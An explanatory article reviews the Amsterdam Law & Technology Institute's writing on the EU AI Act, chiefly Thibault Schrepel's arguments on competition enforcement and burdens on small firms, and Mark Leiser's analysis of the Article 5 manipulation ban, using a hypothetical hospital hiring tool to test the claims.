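# The Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute's Work on the EU AI Act

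## What is ALTI, and what has it published on the AI Act?

The Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute (ALTI) is a research and teaching group in the law faculty of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). Its members work on digital services, smart devices, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. According to VU Amsterdam's page on the institute, they are all interested in whether new technology fits existing law and, where it does not, what new law should look like. Several have written about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The best known is Thibault Schrepel, a competition lawyer. He argues that the Act will change the work of competition agencies and burden small firms more than large ones, and that the EU has left itself few ways to correct it.

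### The institute and its members

ALTI began in about 2018 and held its official kickoff on 8 November 2021. *New research program Law & Technology, and new co-directors ALTI* (2023), a notice on VU's research portal, traces the institute back to the Computer/Law Institute (1984) and the Center for Law and Internet (2010).

The notice also announced new co-directors for ALTI and a new research programme, which is broader than the institute. VU Amsterdam's *Law & Technology* page describes the programme as a home for all the university's legal academics interested in technology, including specialists in space law and digital tax. It names Schrepel as the programme's director, a post separate from the directorship of ALTI. Schrepel is also an associate professor of law at VU and a faculty affiliate of CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford University.

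The AI Act takes up a small part of the members' time. In April 2023 the institute hosted the annual conference of BILETA, a British and Irish association for technology and law. ALTI (2023) reported that more than 80 people attended in person and more than 40 online. ALTI's *May Newsletter* (2023) covers a panel on deceptive web design, a moot court on anti-satellite weapons and Schrepel's talks on antitrust. Competition law has remained a regular interest. ALTI (2025) announced a prize for master's theses in the field and a lecture by Frédéric Jenny on its "five crises", both for the end of 2025.

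### The AI Act up to 2024

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants would carry heavy duties and software for recommending films almost none. A model that can do both jobs, and thousands of others, is hard to classify this way. The problem became urgent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* reports that the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products.

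The European Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act in June 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 8 December 2023. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first provisions, the bans, took effect on 2 February 2025, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

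For AI systems the Act has four levels:

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans certain uses outright, among them some forms of manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- **High-risk systems.** These include systems for hiring, education, policing and the courts, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a shorter list of duties.
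- **Systems with transparency duties.** A chatbot's users must be able to learn that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- **Everything else.** The Act adds almost no duties here, though it encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act regulates general-purpose models under a different scheme, based on their capability. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are lighter for open-source models. The Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations does so. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

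Member states are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Each must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market comply, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Much of this system comes from EU product safety law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies two difficulties with this approach. Product safety law is enforced sector by sector, with separate regimes for medical devices and other goods, while the Act covers AI in general. The Act also adds fundamental rights to the health and safety protections of the older regimes, and these rights are much harder to test for in a product.

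### What other members have written

The earliest ALTI piece on the draft Act is *AI: We Need Another Hero!*, a short piece from January 2023 by Tina van der Linden-Smith. Van der Linden-Smith (2023) pointed out that a high-risk system can meet every requirement and still produce discriminatory or unfair results. The draft relied on a human overseer to catch them, and she asked whether that was realistic. ALTI (2023) circulated the piece in its February newsletter. Her doubt also applies to the adopted text. Article 14 provides for overseers who stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on a system's output, but an overseer who is aware of it may still lack the time or information to disagree with the system.

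The longest treatment by a member other than Schrepel is Mark Leiser's *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (2024), on the ban on manipulation. Leiser, who signed the article as a member of ALTI and now works as a consultant and visiting professor in Riga, specialises in "dark patterns", designs that lead people into choices they did not intend. He divides them by how hard they are to detect. Anyone can see a pre-ticked box, but some designs can be detected only through their consequences. The hardest to find are in the architecture of a service, such as software that responds more slowly when a user tries to opt out. Leiser and Santos studied enforcement decisions and concluded that this deeper kind of deceptive design is wrongly attributed to the user interface.

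The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, bans deceptive interfaces only on online platforms and, on Leiser's reading, only at the surface. He therefore looks to Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act to reach what lies beneath the interface, and finds that it applies only if many conditions are met. Someone must market or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

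Leiser argues that the key terms have no settled meaning. Psychologists and lawyers do not agree on where conscious influence ends or what counts as psychological harm, and a regulator would also have to prove that the technique caused the harm. He imagines a system that detects a user's boredom and emits an imperceptible sound to prolong the session. This technique is clearly subliminal, but it is much less clear whether an extra half hour online is "significant harm".

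Leiser seems right about proof. His point about consciousness is weaker than he suggests, because the adopted wording also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that a person may well notice. He lists that alternative himself, yet later treats subliminal influence as a condition of every violation. Parts of the article seem to address earlier drafts. He calls for a definition of "personality traits", a term from Parliament's version that the final clause does not use. He also calls for the adoption of Parliament's language on informed decisions, which the final clause already contains. Recital 29 of the adopted Act, which is explanatory and not binding, refers to health and financial interests and to harms that accumulate over time, so a court has somewhat more guidance on harm than Leiser allows.

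He wants courts to read Article 5(1)(a) as covering any subconscious influence that could cause physical or psychological harm. This would remove the word "significant" from the test, which is more than interpretation normally permits. *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, a summary of the article in the University of Pennsylvania's Regulatory Review, treats the proposal as a redraft for policymakers, which is the more natural reading. The gap he wants to fill may also be smaller than it looks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act already strictly regulate manipulation that uses personal data or takes place on online platforms.

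Schrepel also finds Article 5 vague, but he fears that the ban could cover parts of ordinary AI-based advertising, while Leiser fears that manipulative systems will escape it. This difference between two members of the institute is a good reason to treat each text as its author's own view.

A third member, Silvia De Conca, has co-written a chapter on the same bans with Maria-Lucia Rebrean of Leiden University, covering both manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. It appears in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues, 2026), a commentary of more than 700 pages published in May 2026. The table of contents lists De Conca's affiliation as VU.

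### What competition law forbids

Schrepel's papers come from a different field, competition law. EU competition law rests on two prohibitions in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 forbids collusion, so firms may not agree to fix prices, share out markets or rig bids. Competitors may also break the rule by exchanging sensitive information, such as planned prices, that lets them align their conduct without a formal agreement. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position. A firm may dominate a market, but it may not use that power to shut out rivals or exploit customers. The Commission and the national competition agencies enforce both articles, and firms can challenge their decisions in court.

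Schrepel's guide is largely about how competition enforcement and the AI Act interact. Competition agencies mostly act after a suspected breach by a particular firm, while the AI Act imposes duties before a product reaches the market, even on firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

### Schrepel's papers

The guide first appeared as a working paper, Schrepel's *Decoding the AI Act* (2023), subtitled "A Critical Guide for Competition Experts". Schrepel (2023) included it in his October 2023 reading list as a paper on SSRN, an online repository where scholars post work before journal publication. A short introduction, Network Law Review's *What competition experts should know about the AI Act*, gives two reasons why specialists who had just learned the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, needed to study another statute. The first is that the Act would give supervisory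 authorities new powers that would also benefit competition agencies. It would also affect computational antitrust, the use of computing tools to detect and analyse breaches of competition law. The second is that such a broad law would alter competition itself, because a growing share of firms use AI or sell products that contain it.

Network Law Review posted that introduction on 23 October 2023. The Commission's proposal was then two and a half years old, and Parliament had settled its position in June. Negotiators were next due to meet on the Act on 24 October, according to Lexology's *AI Act on the horizon* (2023), and they reached a deal less than seven weeks after the introduction was posted. A working paper published in late October could still reach the negotiators, but it was late to try to change the structure of the law.

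The revised version came out in the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* in 2025. In 2023 Schrepel wrote about a draft of the Act and ended with suggestions for making it friendlier to competition. In 2025 he analyses the regulation as adopted, including the chapter on general-purpose models. He leaves out most of the earlier suggestions, apart from a few remarks on which of them the final text reflects, so readers who want to know what he asked lawmakers to do need the 2023 version. Schrepel taught the Act to third-year VU students in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and he credits those classes with showing him which proposals were most controversial.

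Schrepel ends the analysis in his 2025 article by complaining that the Act lacks the means to adapt, and he develops this theme in later work. *Adaptive Regulation* takes its title from his term for law whose makers monitor its effects and revise it in an orderly way. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* and a November 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review continue the argument. Schrepel wrote most of ALTI's known work on the Act, including all of the competition analysis. Leiser's paper is the only other long piece, and it deals with a single article of the Act.

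Schrepel says in the 2025 article that he neither received nor relied on external funding for it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre that is often critical of technology regulation, lists the 2023 version as affiliate scholarship. The listing is not evidence that the centre paid for the work, but it does show a link between Schrepel and the centre that readers may want to consider when reading the paper's assessment of the costs of regulation.

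## How does the AI Act change the enforcement of competition law?

The Commission wrote in its 2021 proposal that the AI Act would apply "without prejudice" to EU competition law. Schrepel disputes this in the second part of his 2025 article. He argues that competition agencies will receive information they could not have demanded themselves, that some agencies will face strict rules when they use AI against cartels, and that the Act's transparency duties may make collusion easier. He bases these arguments on the wording of the law because the provisions did not yet apply when he wrote.

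In an invented example that helps test these claims, a software company sells a recruitment tool to five hospital groups in one city. The tool ranks applicants for nursing jobs and suggests a starting salary based on past offers from all five groups, which the vendor used as training data. Annex III of the Act classifies hiring tools like this one as high-risk (Springlex, *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*). The hospitals also compete for nurses, and competition law applies to employers as it does to sellers. In June 2025 the Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included an agreement not to poach each other's staff.

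### What competition agencies may learn

If the market surveillance authority wants to know whether the tool discriminates, Article 74(12) entitles it to the vendor's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. Article 74(13) also gives it access to the source code, but only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has exhausted the tests it can run on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, stress that even access to documentation and data is limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's task.

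The inspectors find the pooled salary offers in the training data. Although the authority was not looking for them, Article 74(2) requires it to report annually to the Commission and the relevant national competition agencies any information from its surveillance work that "may be of potential interest" for competition law. The Digital Omnibus did not change this clause, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page.

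Schrepel contrasts this with Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases. Under that regulation, the Commission may request the information it needs, but it must state what it is investigating and explain how the information relates to the suspected infringement. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission's reasons were too brief and generic. Schrepel argues that the Commission likewise cannot demand a firm's algorithm merely because it is investigating the firm. The AI Act would therefore change when agencies get information and what kind they get. He concludes that the Act creates a way to monitor every company's compliance with competition law, and that agencies will "undoubtedly" use the reports to open investigations.

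The AI Act lets supervisors pass their findings to competition agencies, but it does not transfer their powers. This is much narrower than Schrepel's 2023 claim in Network Law Review that the supervisors' new powers "will transfer to competition agencies". A competition agency cannot use Article 74(2) to order a search, and Schrepel himself notes that information flows in one direction. The supervisors' special access to data and code covers only high-risk systems, which are a minority, although they can also inspect premises and act against other risky AI systems under the EU's general market surveillance rules. Schrepel also overstates the limits of the existing competition rules. Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission investigate a whole sector without suspecting any particular firm, as it did with online commerce from 2015.

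Annual reporting weakens the mechanism further. The Commission's and Parliament's drafts required reports "without delay", but the adopted clause requires them once a year, so a tip about the hospitals could be almost a year old when it arrives. Someone trained in product safety must also recognise a competition problem in a table of salaries. That would be easier in Hungary, where a government resolution of September 2024, cited by Schrepel, provides for representatives of the national competition authority in the new market surveillance body.

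The confidentiality rules limit how authorities collect information more than how they pass it on. Under Article 78, authorities must protect trade secrets and source code, may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess an AI system's risks and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. So inspectors could not demand the hospitals' future pay plans just to help a competition agency. But paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and obligations to exchange information, and the annual report is one of those obligations. It is less clear whether the authority may attach the salary data or only describe it. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou complain that the Act contains no detail on how authorities should share information.

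Competition law has its own purpose rule, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which allows agencies to use information collected under that regulation's investigative powers only for the purpose for which they acquired it. The rule does not cover material that a market surveillance authority sends them. The nearest precedent is a 1992 case about Spanish banks, in which the Court of Justice held that national authorities could use what the banks had told the Commission to justify opening their own case, but not as evidence. If the courts took the same approach here, the agency could use the report only as a tip. It would then have to request the evidence from the hospitals and the vendor and state its reasons, so much of the protection that Schrepel thinks the Act bypasses would survive.

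Schrepel's "undoubtedly" expresses a forecast, because there has been little time to observe any of this. Article 74 has applied only since August 2026, so the first full reporting year is not over. The duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to write the documentation that inspectors would read, do not apply yet. There have also been delays in setting up national governance, according to Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus.

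### When an agency's own AI is high-risk

Competition agencies have their own reasons to want AI, which could help them detect cartels. Many cartel cases begin when a member confesses in return for immunity, so a cartel may never be discovered if no member confesses. De Cooman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence & Detection of Anticompetitive Behaviours*, cites an estimate that agencies detect only about 15% of cartels. Agencies can also look for cartels with screening software, which searches bids, prices or market shares for patterns that collusion tends to produce, such as unusually stable prices, and flags them for investigators.

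Schrepel argues that the Act will hold this work back in some countries. An entry in Annex III (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) covers AI that law enforcement authorities use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" when they investigate or prosecute criminal offences. A competition agency counts as such an authority only if it deals with crimes, and member states differ on whether cartels are crimes. By Schrepel's count, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Slovakia and Slovenia have criminal penalties for hardcore cartels, and eight other states have them for bid-rigging. Agencies there would have to meet the high-risk requirements in criminal cases but not in others. He fears that they will therefore avoid using AI in the most harmful cases.

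Jerome De Cooman, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, had already found this split in the draft Act. His *Without Any Prejudice?* (2022) relies on a different clause, about predicting offences by profiling people or assessing the traits and past behaviour of individuals or groups. De Cooman also classifies national laws differently from Schrepel. He lists Finland among the states with no criminal competition law, while Schrepel counts it among those that punish bid-rigging. De Cooman finds that France and Slovakia apply criminal law only in particular circumstances, such as fraud. If two specialists disagree about which states apply criminal law, an agency or a software supplier may also struggle to work out which rules apply.

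De Cooman then considers a way to remove the disparity. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a penalty is criminal, it looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the punishment as well as the state's own label. On that basis, it has treated competition fines as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. If "criminal offences" in the AI Act had this wider meaning, the same rules would apply in every member state.

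De Cooman rejects that reading because a recital in the draft said that AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement. The European courts treat tax and customs penalties as criminal in the wider sense too, so the drafters must have meant the narrower sense. The adopted recital keeps this exclusion and extends it to financial intelligence units, which supports his argument. He is still arguing by analogy, since the lawmakers could have named competition agencies and did not. His reading leaves different standards under a law meant to harmonise them, and he asked the lawmakers to clarify the point.

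Both authors probably overstate what happens to screening tools under the adopted text. Software that compares the five hospitals' salary offers and flags that they rise together would give investigators a reason to look, but it would not evaluate the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page places pattern detection outside the evidence-reliability category. It also places software that flags suspicious financial transactions outside the profiling category, unless the software also assesses individuals. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that tools intended to assess only companies fall outside the uses that Annex III limits to natural persons. None of these examples concerns a competition agency, and guidelines do not bind the courts, but they weigh clearly against Schrepel's conclusion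 for ordinary cartel screens.

His argument works better later in an investigation. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that detects forged documents or assesses the credibility of informants. Breaches of competition law can be crimes in Ireland, so an Irish investigator who used AI to decide whether to believe a hospital manager seeking immunity could well be using a high-risk system. The same software would probably not be high-risk in a German investigation of the hospitals, because Germany's specific cartel offence concerns bid-rigging, and coordinating nurses' pay does not involve a tender. Even in bid-rigging cases, German prosecutors pursue the individuals while the Federal Cartel Office fines the companies in administrative proceedings. Counting the states with a criminal offence therefore exaggerates how many competition agencies the rule affects.

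Schrepel points out that AI which helps judges research and interpret facts and law is also high-risk, apart from purely administrative uses such as anonymising judgments. This applies whether or not the case is criminal, so a tool that helped a judge in this way to review a cartel fine would be high-risk in any member state.

Schrepel and De Cooman also differ on whether the high-risk duties are mainly a burden. Schrepel stresses that they discourage agencies from using AI, while De Cooman treats the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight as a model for cartel screens, even those the rules do not cover. A tool trained only on cartels that agencies have caught may miss the ones that hide better, and officials may trust its red flags too much. Competition law already requires some of the same discipline. The Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before a surprise inspection,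 and De Cooman argues that "the AI system said so" would not be enough. An official would have to explain which factors the software weighed and how much its recommendation influenced the decision, which would also be part of complying with the Act.

### Logs, shared documents and the safety defence

Schrepel's last argument is that companies could misuse information the Act makes them keep or share. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs. Logs can show when a customer used a system, what it decided and which other software it runs. Schrepel worries that a provider could exploit this information, and draws a comparison with the Commission's case against Amazon over its use of data from independent sellers on its marketplace. He also reads Articles 16 and 23 to 25 as requiring wide access to documentation along the supply chain.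 Importers and distributors must check that others have complied, and a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider. He argues that these firms will need to see training data and logs, from which competitors could learn each other's strategies and align their conduct.

The articles as adopted in 2024 require providers to retain logs under their control (Article 19), but not to send them to rivals. An importer must verify that the provider has assessed the system and written the technical documentation, and must keep copies of the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. A distributor checks for the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions. Neither needs to know how customers used the system. The same is broadly true of general-purpose models. Margoni and King (2026) write in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that sensitive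 information about these models goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

Article 25 gives Schrepel's argument more support. If another software firm rebrands the hospital tool, the original vendor must give that firm the information and technical access it needs to comply. The two may be competitors, so the Act can require a company to help its rival. But the article protects trade secrets, and the rebranding firm mostly needs an explanation of how the system works. A careless vendor might also hand over the salary data, but it would be hard to argue that the Act required it to.

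The main danger for the hospitals is the vendor's position between them. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which rivals coordinate through a common supplier without speaking to each other. The vendor holds all five groups' salary offers because it chose to train on them, which it could have done without the AI Act. The Act's logging duty adds a record of who received which suggestion and perhaps who followed it. That record could help the vendor police a cartel or help a competition agency prove one.

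Schrepel expects firms accused of such exchanges to defend them on safety grounds. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, non-confidential technical information on matters such as standards or health and safety is not usually commercially sensitive. A firm could argue that logs and documentation fall into this category because the Act requires them for safety, or that the gain in safety outweighs the harm to competition. Schrepel says agencies will have to consider this defence, though he does not say it would succeed. He suggests the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national authorities meet, as a place to discuss it.

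The hospitals would probably lose, because their salary offers are confidential and nothing in the Act requires them to pool the offers. The Court of Justice held in *Ladbroke Racing* (1997) that legislation excuses anticompetitive conduct only where it leaves firms no room to act independently. Recital 45 of the AI Act also states that practices prohibited by competition law remain prohibited. Wolters Kluwer's *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act*, a 2024 blog post, says that breaching a regulation does not in itself breach antitrust law, or the reverse. It adds that compliance with other laws can still be a clue when authorities judge a dominant firm's conduct, as the Court accepted in *Meta Platforms* (2023). A defence based on the Act would be more credible if two rival vendors exchanged reports of how their tools misjudged foreign nursing diplomas and left out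 prices and customers.

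## Does the Act favour large firms and keep others out?

The rest of Schrepel's 2025 article is about how the Act affects competition. He credits the Act with preventing a patchwork of national rules, but argues that it favours firms that can afford to comply and makes the single market harder to enter. Nobody can yet observe the effect of the high-risk duties, so he relies on the wording of the Act and on experience with earlier laws. He is persuasive about fixed costs and much less so about neutrality.

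### Predictable systems and neutral rules

The Act regulates most AI by its use, whatever the technique behind it. Schrepel objects that this treats safe and risky designs alike. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while a nondeterministic one, such as a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, may not. A developer who has reduced the risk by building a deterministic system still has to meet every high-risk duty, which Schrepel thinks penalises the safer design. He would reserve the strictest duties for nondeterministic systems in high-risk uses.

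However, determinism is a poor guide to harm. If the vendor of the hospital recruitment tool made it fully deterministic, but the tool had learned from past decisions to mark down nurses who took a career break, it would mark down the same nurse every time. Repeatability helps an auditor, who can resubmit the nurse's application without the break and see what changes, but it doesn't help the nurse until somebody runs that test. A tool that drew lots between equally qualified applicants would be nondeterministic and possibly fairer. Developers can also make many language models close to deterministic by turning off random sampling. Such a model would be just as likely to misjudge an unfamiliar CV, but it might qualify for the lighter regime under Schrepel's proposal.

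Schrepel's idea of neutrality is also unusual. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) find three meanings of the term in EU law. The law may treat functionally equivalent technologies alike, use wording that survives technical change, or leave the path of innovation to firms and their customers. Schrepel says neutrality requires different burdens for different designs, which is nearly the opposite of the first meaning. Meyers and colleagues accept a technical criterion where it is a reasonable proxy for risk, but the example of the recruitment tool suggests that determinism is not one. They consider the Act's definition of an AI system neutral because it covers systems built on logical rules as well as those that learn from data or by trial and error. They object mainly to the computing thresholds for general-purpose models. They wrote the paper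 for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents.

The Act already makes part of the distinction Schrepel wants. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Article 6(3) takes some systems for narrow procedural tasks out of the high-risk category, unless they profile individuals. Both provisions depend on what the software does, which seems a better test than whether its output varies.

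### Fixed costs and the GDPR comparison

Documenting a hiring tool takes roughly the same work whether the vendor has three customers or three thousand, so a small vendor pays more per sale. Schrepel argues that lawmakers repeated a mistake they made in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies much the same rules to firms of every size. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, adds duties as a platform gains users.

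His figures come from a 2024 working paper by Demirer and colleagues. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored on average 26% less data than comparable US firms, and their computation had fallen by about 15%. Schrepel also reports that the GDPR raised the cost of storing data by about 20%, and presents the drop in storage as the result. But the researchers first observed how firms changed their use of a large cloud provider, then used an economic model to infer what rise in costs would explain the change. Some of the drop may also have been intended, since the GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need.

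The comparison is between European and American firms, so it does not show that small European firms lost ground to large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), whom Schrepel also cites, provide more direct evidence. They found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors after the GDPR took effect and were more likely to drop the smaller vendors. Something similar could happen under the AI Act if hospitals prefer a large supplier because they trust its paperwork.

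The GDPR evidence therefore makes the mechanism plausible, but it cannot show how large the effect will be. The GDPR covers almost every firm that keeps records on customers or staff, while the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on the much smaller group that provides high-risk systems or the most capable models.

The Commission answered in 2021 that the high-risk duties are strictly necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights, so it could not limit them to certain companies. Schrepel replies that the Act exempts military and national security systems, which he thinks proves that lawmakers could have graduated the duties. This reply is weak because those exemptions reflect the limits of the EU's powers over defence and national security, not the cost of compliance. A nurse whom a tool unfairly rejects also loses the same job whatever the size of its vendor. The number of people exposed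 to a system is a better reason for graduated duties, and Schrepel's 2023 draft proposed tying the strictest ones to user numbers.

### What a small provider has to write

Schrepel's main example is Article 11, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling it and to keep that documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's design and the reasons for it, the origin and labelling of the training data, signed test reports, arrangements for human oversight and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The hospital vendor would have to explain where it got its salary data, what the tool optimises for and how accurate it is for particular groups of applicants.

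Schrepel concludes that a provider needs technical and legal staff, and doubts that a start-up with a couple of employees could manage without cutting critical spending. He compares the task with Microsoft's work after its US antitrust case, when nearly 800 employees took a decade to document how Windows computers communicate with other firms' servers. That comparison is of little use for judging the burden on a start-up describing one product it has just built.

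His explanation of why a provider needs a lawyer contains a mistake. He writes that the documentation must show compliance with rights in Section 2 of the Act, and lists freedom of expression (Article 11), freedom of assembly (Article 12) and freedom of the arts and sciences (Article 13). Those article numbers come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Articles 11 to 13 of the AI Act cover documentation, record-keeping and transparency, so a provider documenting a hiring tool does not have to work through European case law on freedom of assembly.

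A weaker version of Schrepel's claim about legal expertise holds. Annex IV requires documentation of the tests used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and of the foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, so someone has to know what counts as discrimination in recruitment. That is a narrower body of law than Schrepel describes, and a small firm could buy outside advice instead of employing a lawyer.

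Article 11 also lets SMEs supply the Annex IV information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must draw up. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept the form. Schrepel points out that it did not exist when he wrote. He calls the concession "isolated" because no other article in Section 2 makes an exception for SMEs, though the Act contains several other reliefs for them elsewhere.

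### Reliefs and fines

One of them concerns the quality management system, the written procedures by which a provider controls design, testing, data and incident reports. It could be among the largest costs. Renda and colleagues estimated in a 2021 study for the Commission that a firm starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. Even the lower figure is almost 10% of annual sales of €2 million, but about 0.002% of annual sales of €10 billion. The estimate predates the final text, and firms that already have such a system would pay much less. Still, it illustrates Schrepel's point about fixed costs better than his own example does.

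Article 17(2) reduces this burden. The 2024 wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, makes implementation of the system proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. It still requires the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance, so a five-person vendor can have shorter procedures and fewer sign-offs but cannot skip the testing. Article 63 went further by allowing microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, to follow a simplified version of the system, as *Article 63* summarises the 2024 text. The 2026 amendments extended this to other SMEs. However, the relief excludes firms with partner or linked enterprises, which can include a start-up if a larger company owns a quarter of it. Firms that qualify must still meet the duties on risk management, data, documentation, logging and human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 63* page.

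Under the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 62* page, member states must give SMEs training and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Fees for conformity assessment must also take account of a firm's size. Lower fees would not help the hospital vendor, because providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance and do not pay a certifier.

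Schrepel doubts that the sandboxes will attract small firms. He objects that a firm must have its plan for real-world testing approved and must collect dated, documented consent from test subjects. But the provisions he cites, Articles 60 and 61, govern tests outside sandboxes. Inside a sandbox, the firm and the authority agree the terms of the test. Article 57 also protects a firm from administrative fines under the Act if it follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Schrepel may still be right that a start-up in a hurry will avoid any process that begins with an application, and he sensibly asks for empirical studies.

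His account of the fines leaves out the separate rule for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). He reports the maximum for most breaches as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, as Article 99(4) provides. But under Article 99(6), which *Chapter XII* reproduces, the maximum for an SME is whichever amount is lower.

| | SME | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €2 million | €10 billion |
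| 3% of turnover | €60,000 | €300 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Rule | Lower amount | Higher amount |
| Maximum fine | €60,000 | €300 million |

Under Article 99(6), both firms risk the same share of turnover. Without it, the small firm could be fined seven and a half times its annual sales. The 2024 text treated firms that had just outgrown the SME category most harshly. A company with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €15 million, a quarter of its sales. The 2026 amendments largely removed this jump in maximum fines by extending the lower cap to small mid-caps, the next size up, except for breaches of the bans.

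None of this makes the burden equal, because the reliefs still leave firms with most of the work. Evidence from firms is thin. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. The themes they identified included a disproportionate burden on SMEs, the avoidance of high-risk products and the use of compliance as a competitive advantage. This supports Schrepel's prediction about who will struggle. But the sample is small, the German AI Association supported the study, and the interviewees mostly described what they expected.

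### Vague duties and the standards bodies

Schrepel also argues that vague wording deters entry, because firms cannot tell what will satisfy the law. One of his examples is the ban on "real-time" facial recognition by police in public places. He writes that a delay of one second would surely count as real time, but that twenty seconds is debatable. The Commission has since suggested, in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, that a delay is too long to count as real time at least when the person has probably left the place. By that test, twenty seconds in a railway station would usually be real time. The uncertainty affects only suppliers to the police and perhaps the makers of a few similar products.

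Schrepel's example from Article 10 matters to many more firms. The Commission's draft required training data to be "free of errors", which was clear but impossible to meet. The adopted text asks for data that is "sufficiently representative" and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Schrepel prefers the adopted text but expects litigation over it. The hospital vendor would have to judge how many foreign-trained nurses its data should include, and a court might later disagree.

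Schrepel overstates the problem in two other articles of the Act. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay alert to over-reliance, not to guarantee that every overseer will. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Schrepel says that a third party's understanding cannot be probed, but a vendor can give the instructions to a few hospital recruiters and check whether they read the scores correctly.

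Meyers and colleagues favour general wording because broad principles last longer as technology changes and let firms choose how to comply. They concede that such rules can be harder for small firms, which must spend more effort on assessing their own choices and talking to regulators. So Schrepel has identified a real problem, but more precise legislation would date faster, which matters more if the Act is as hard to update as he says.

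Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard from one of the European standards bodies is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may also demonstrate compliance in their own way, but Schrepel expects most to choose the standard because it is cheaper and safer. Whoever writes the standards therefore greatly influences the cost of entry. Large firms can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, and could favour methods they already use. Schrepel finds EU law's call for appropriate representation of SMEs too vague and the standards bodies' internal workings opaque.

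Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the joint committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. Business is therefore well represented, but this does not show that large firms outvote small ones, let alone that they have skewed a standard in their favour. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference to a standard, or adopt common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

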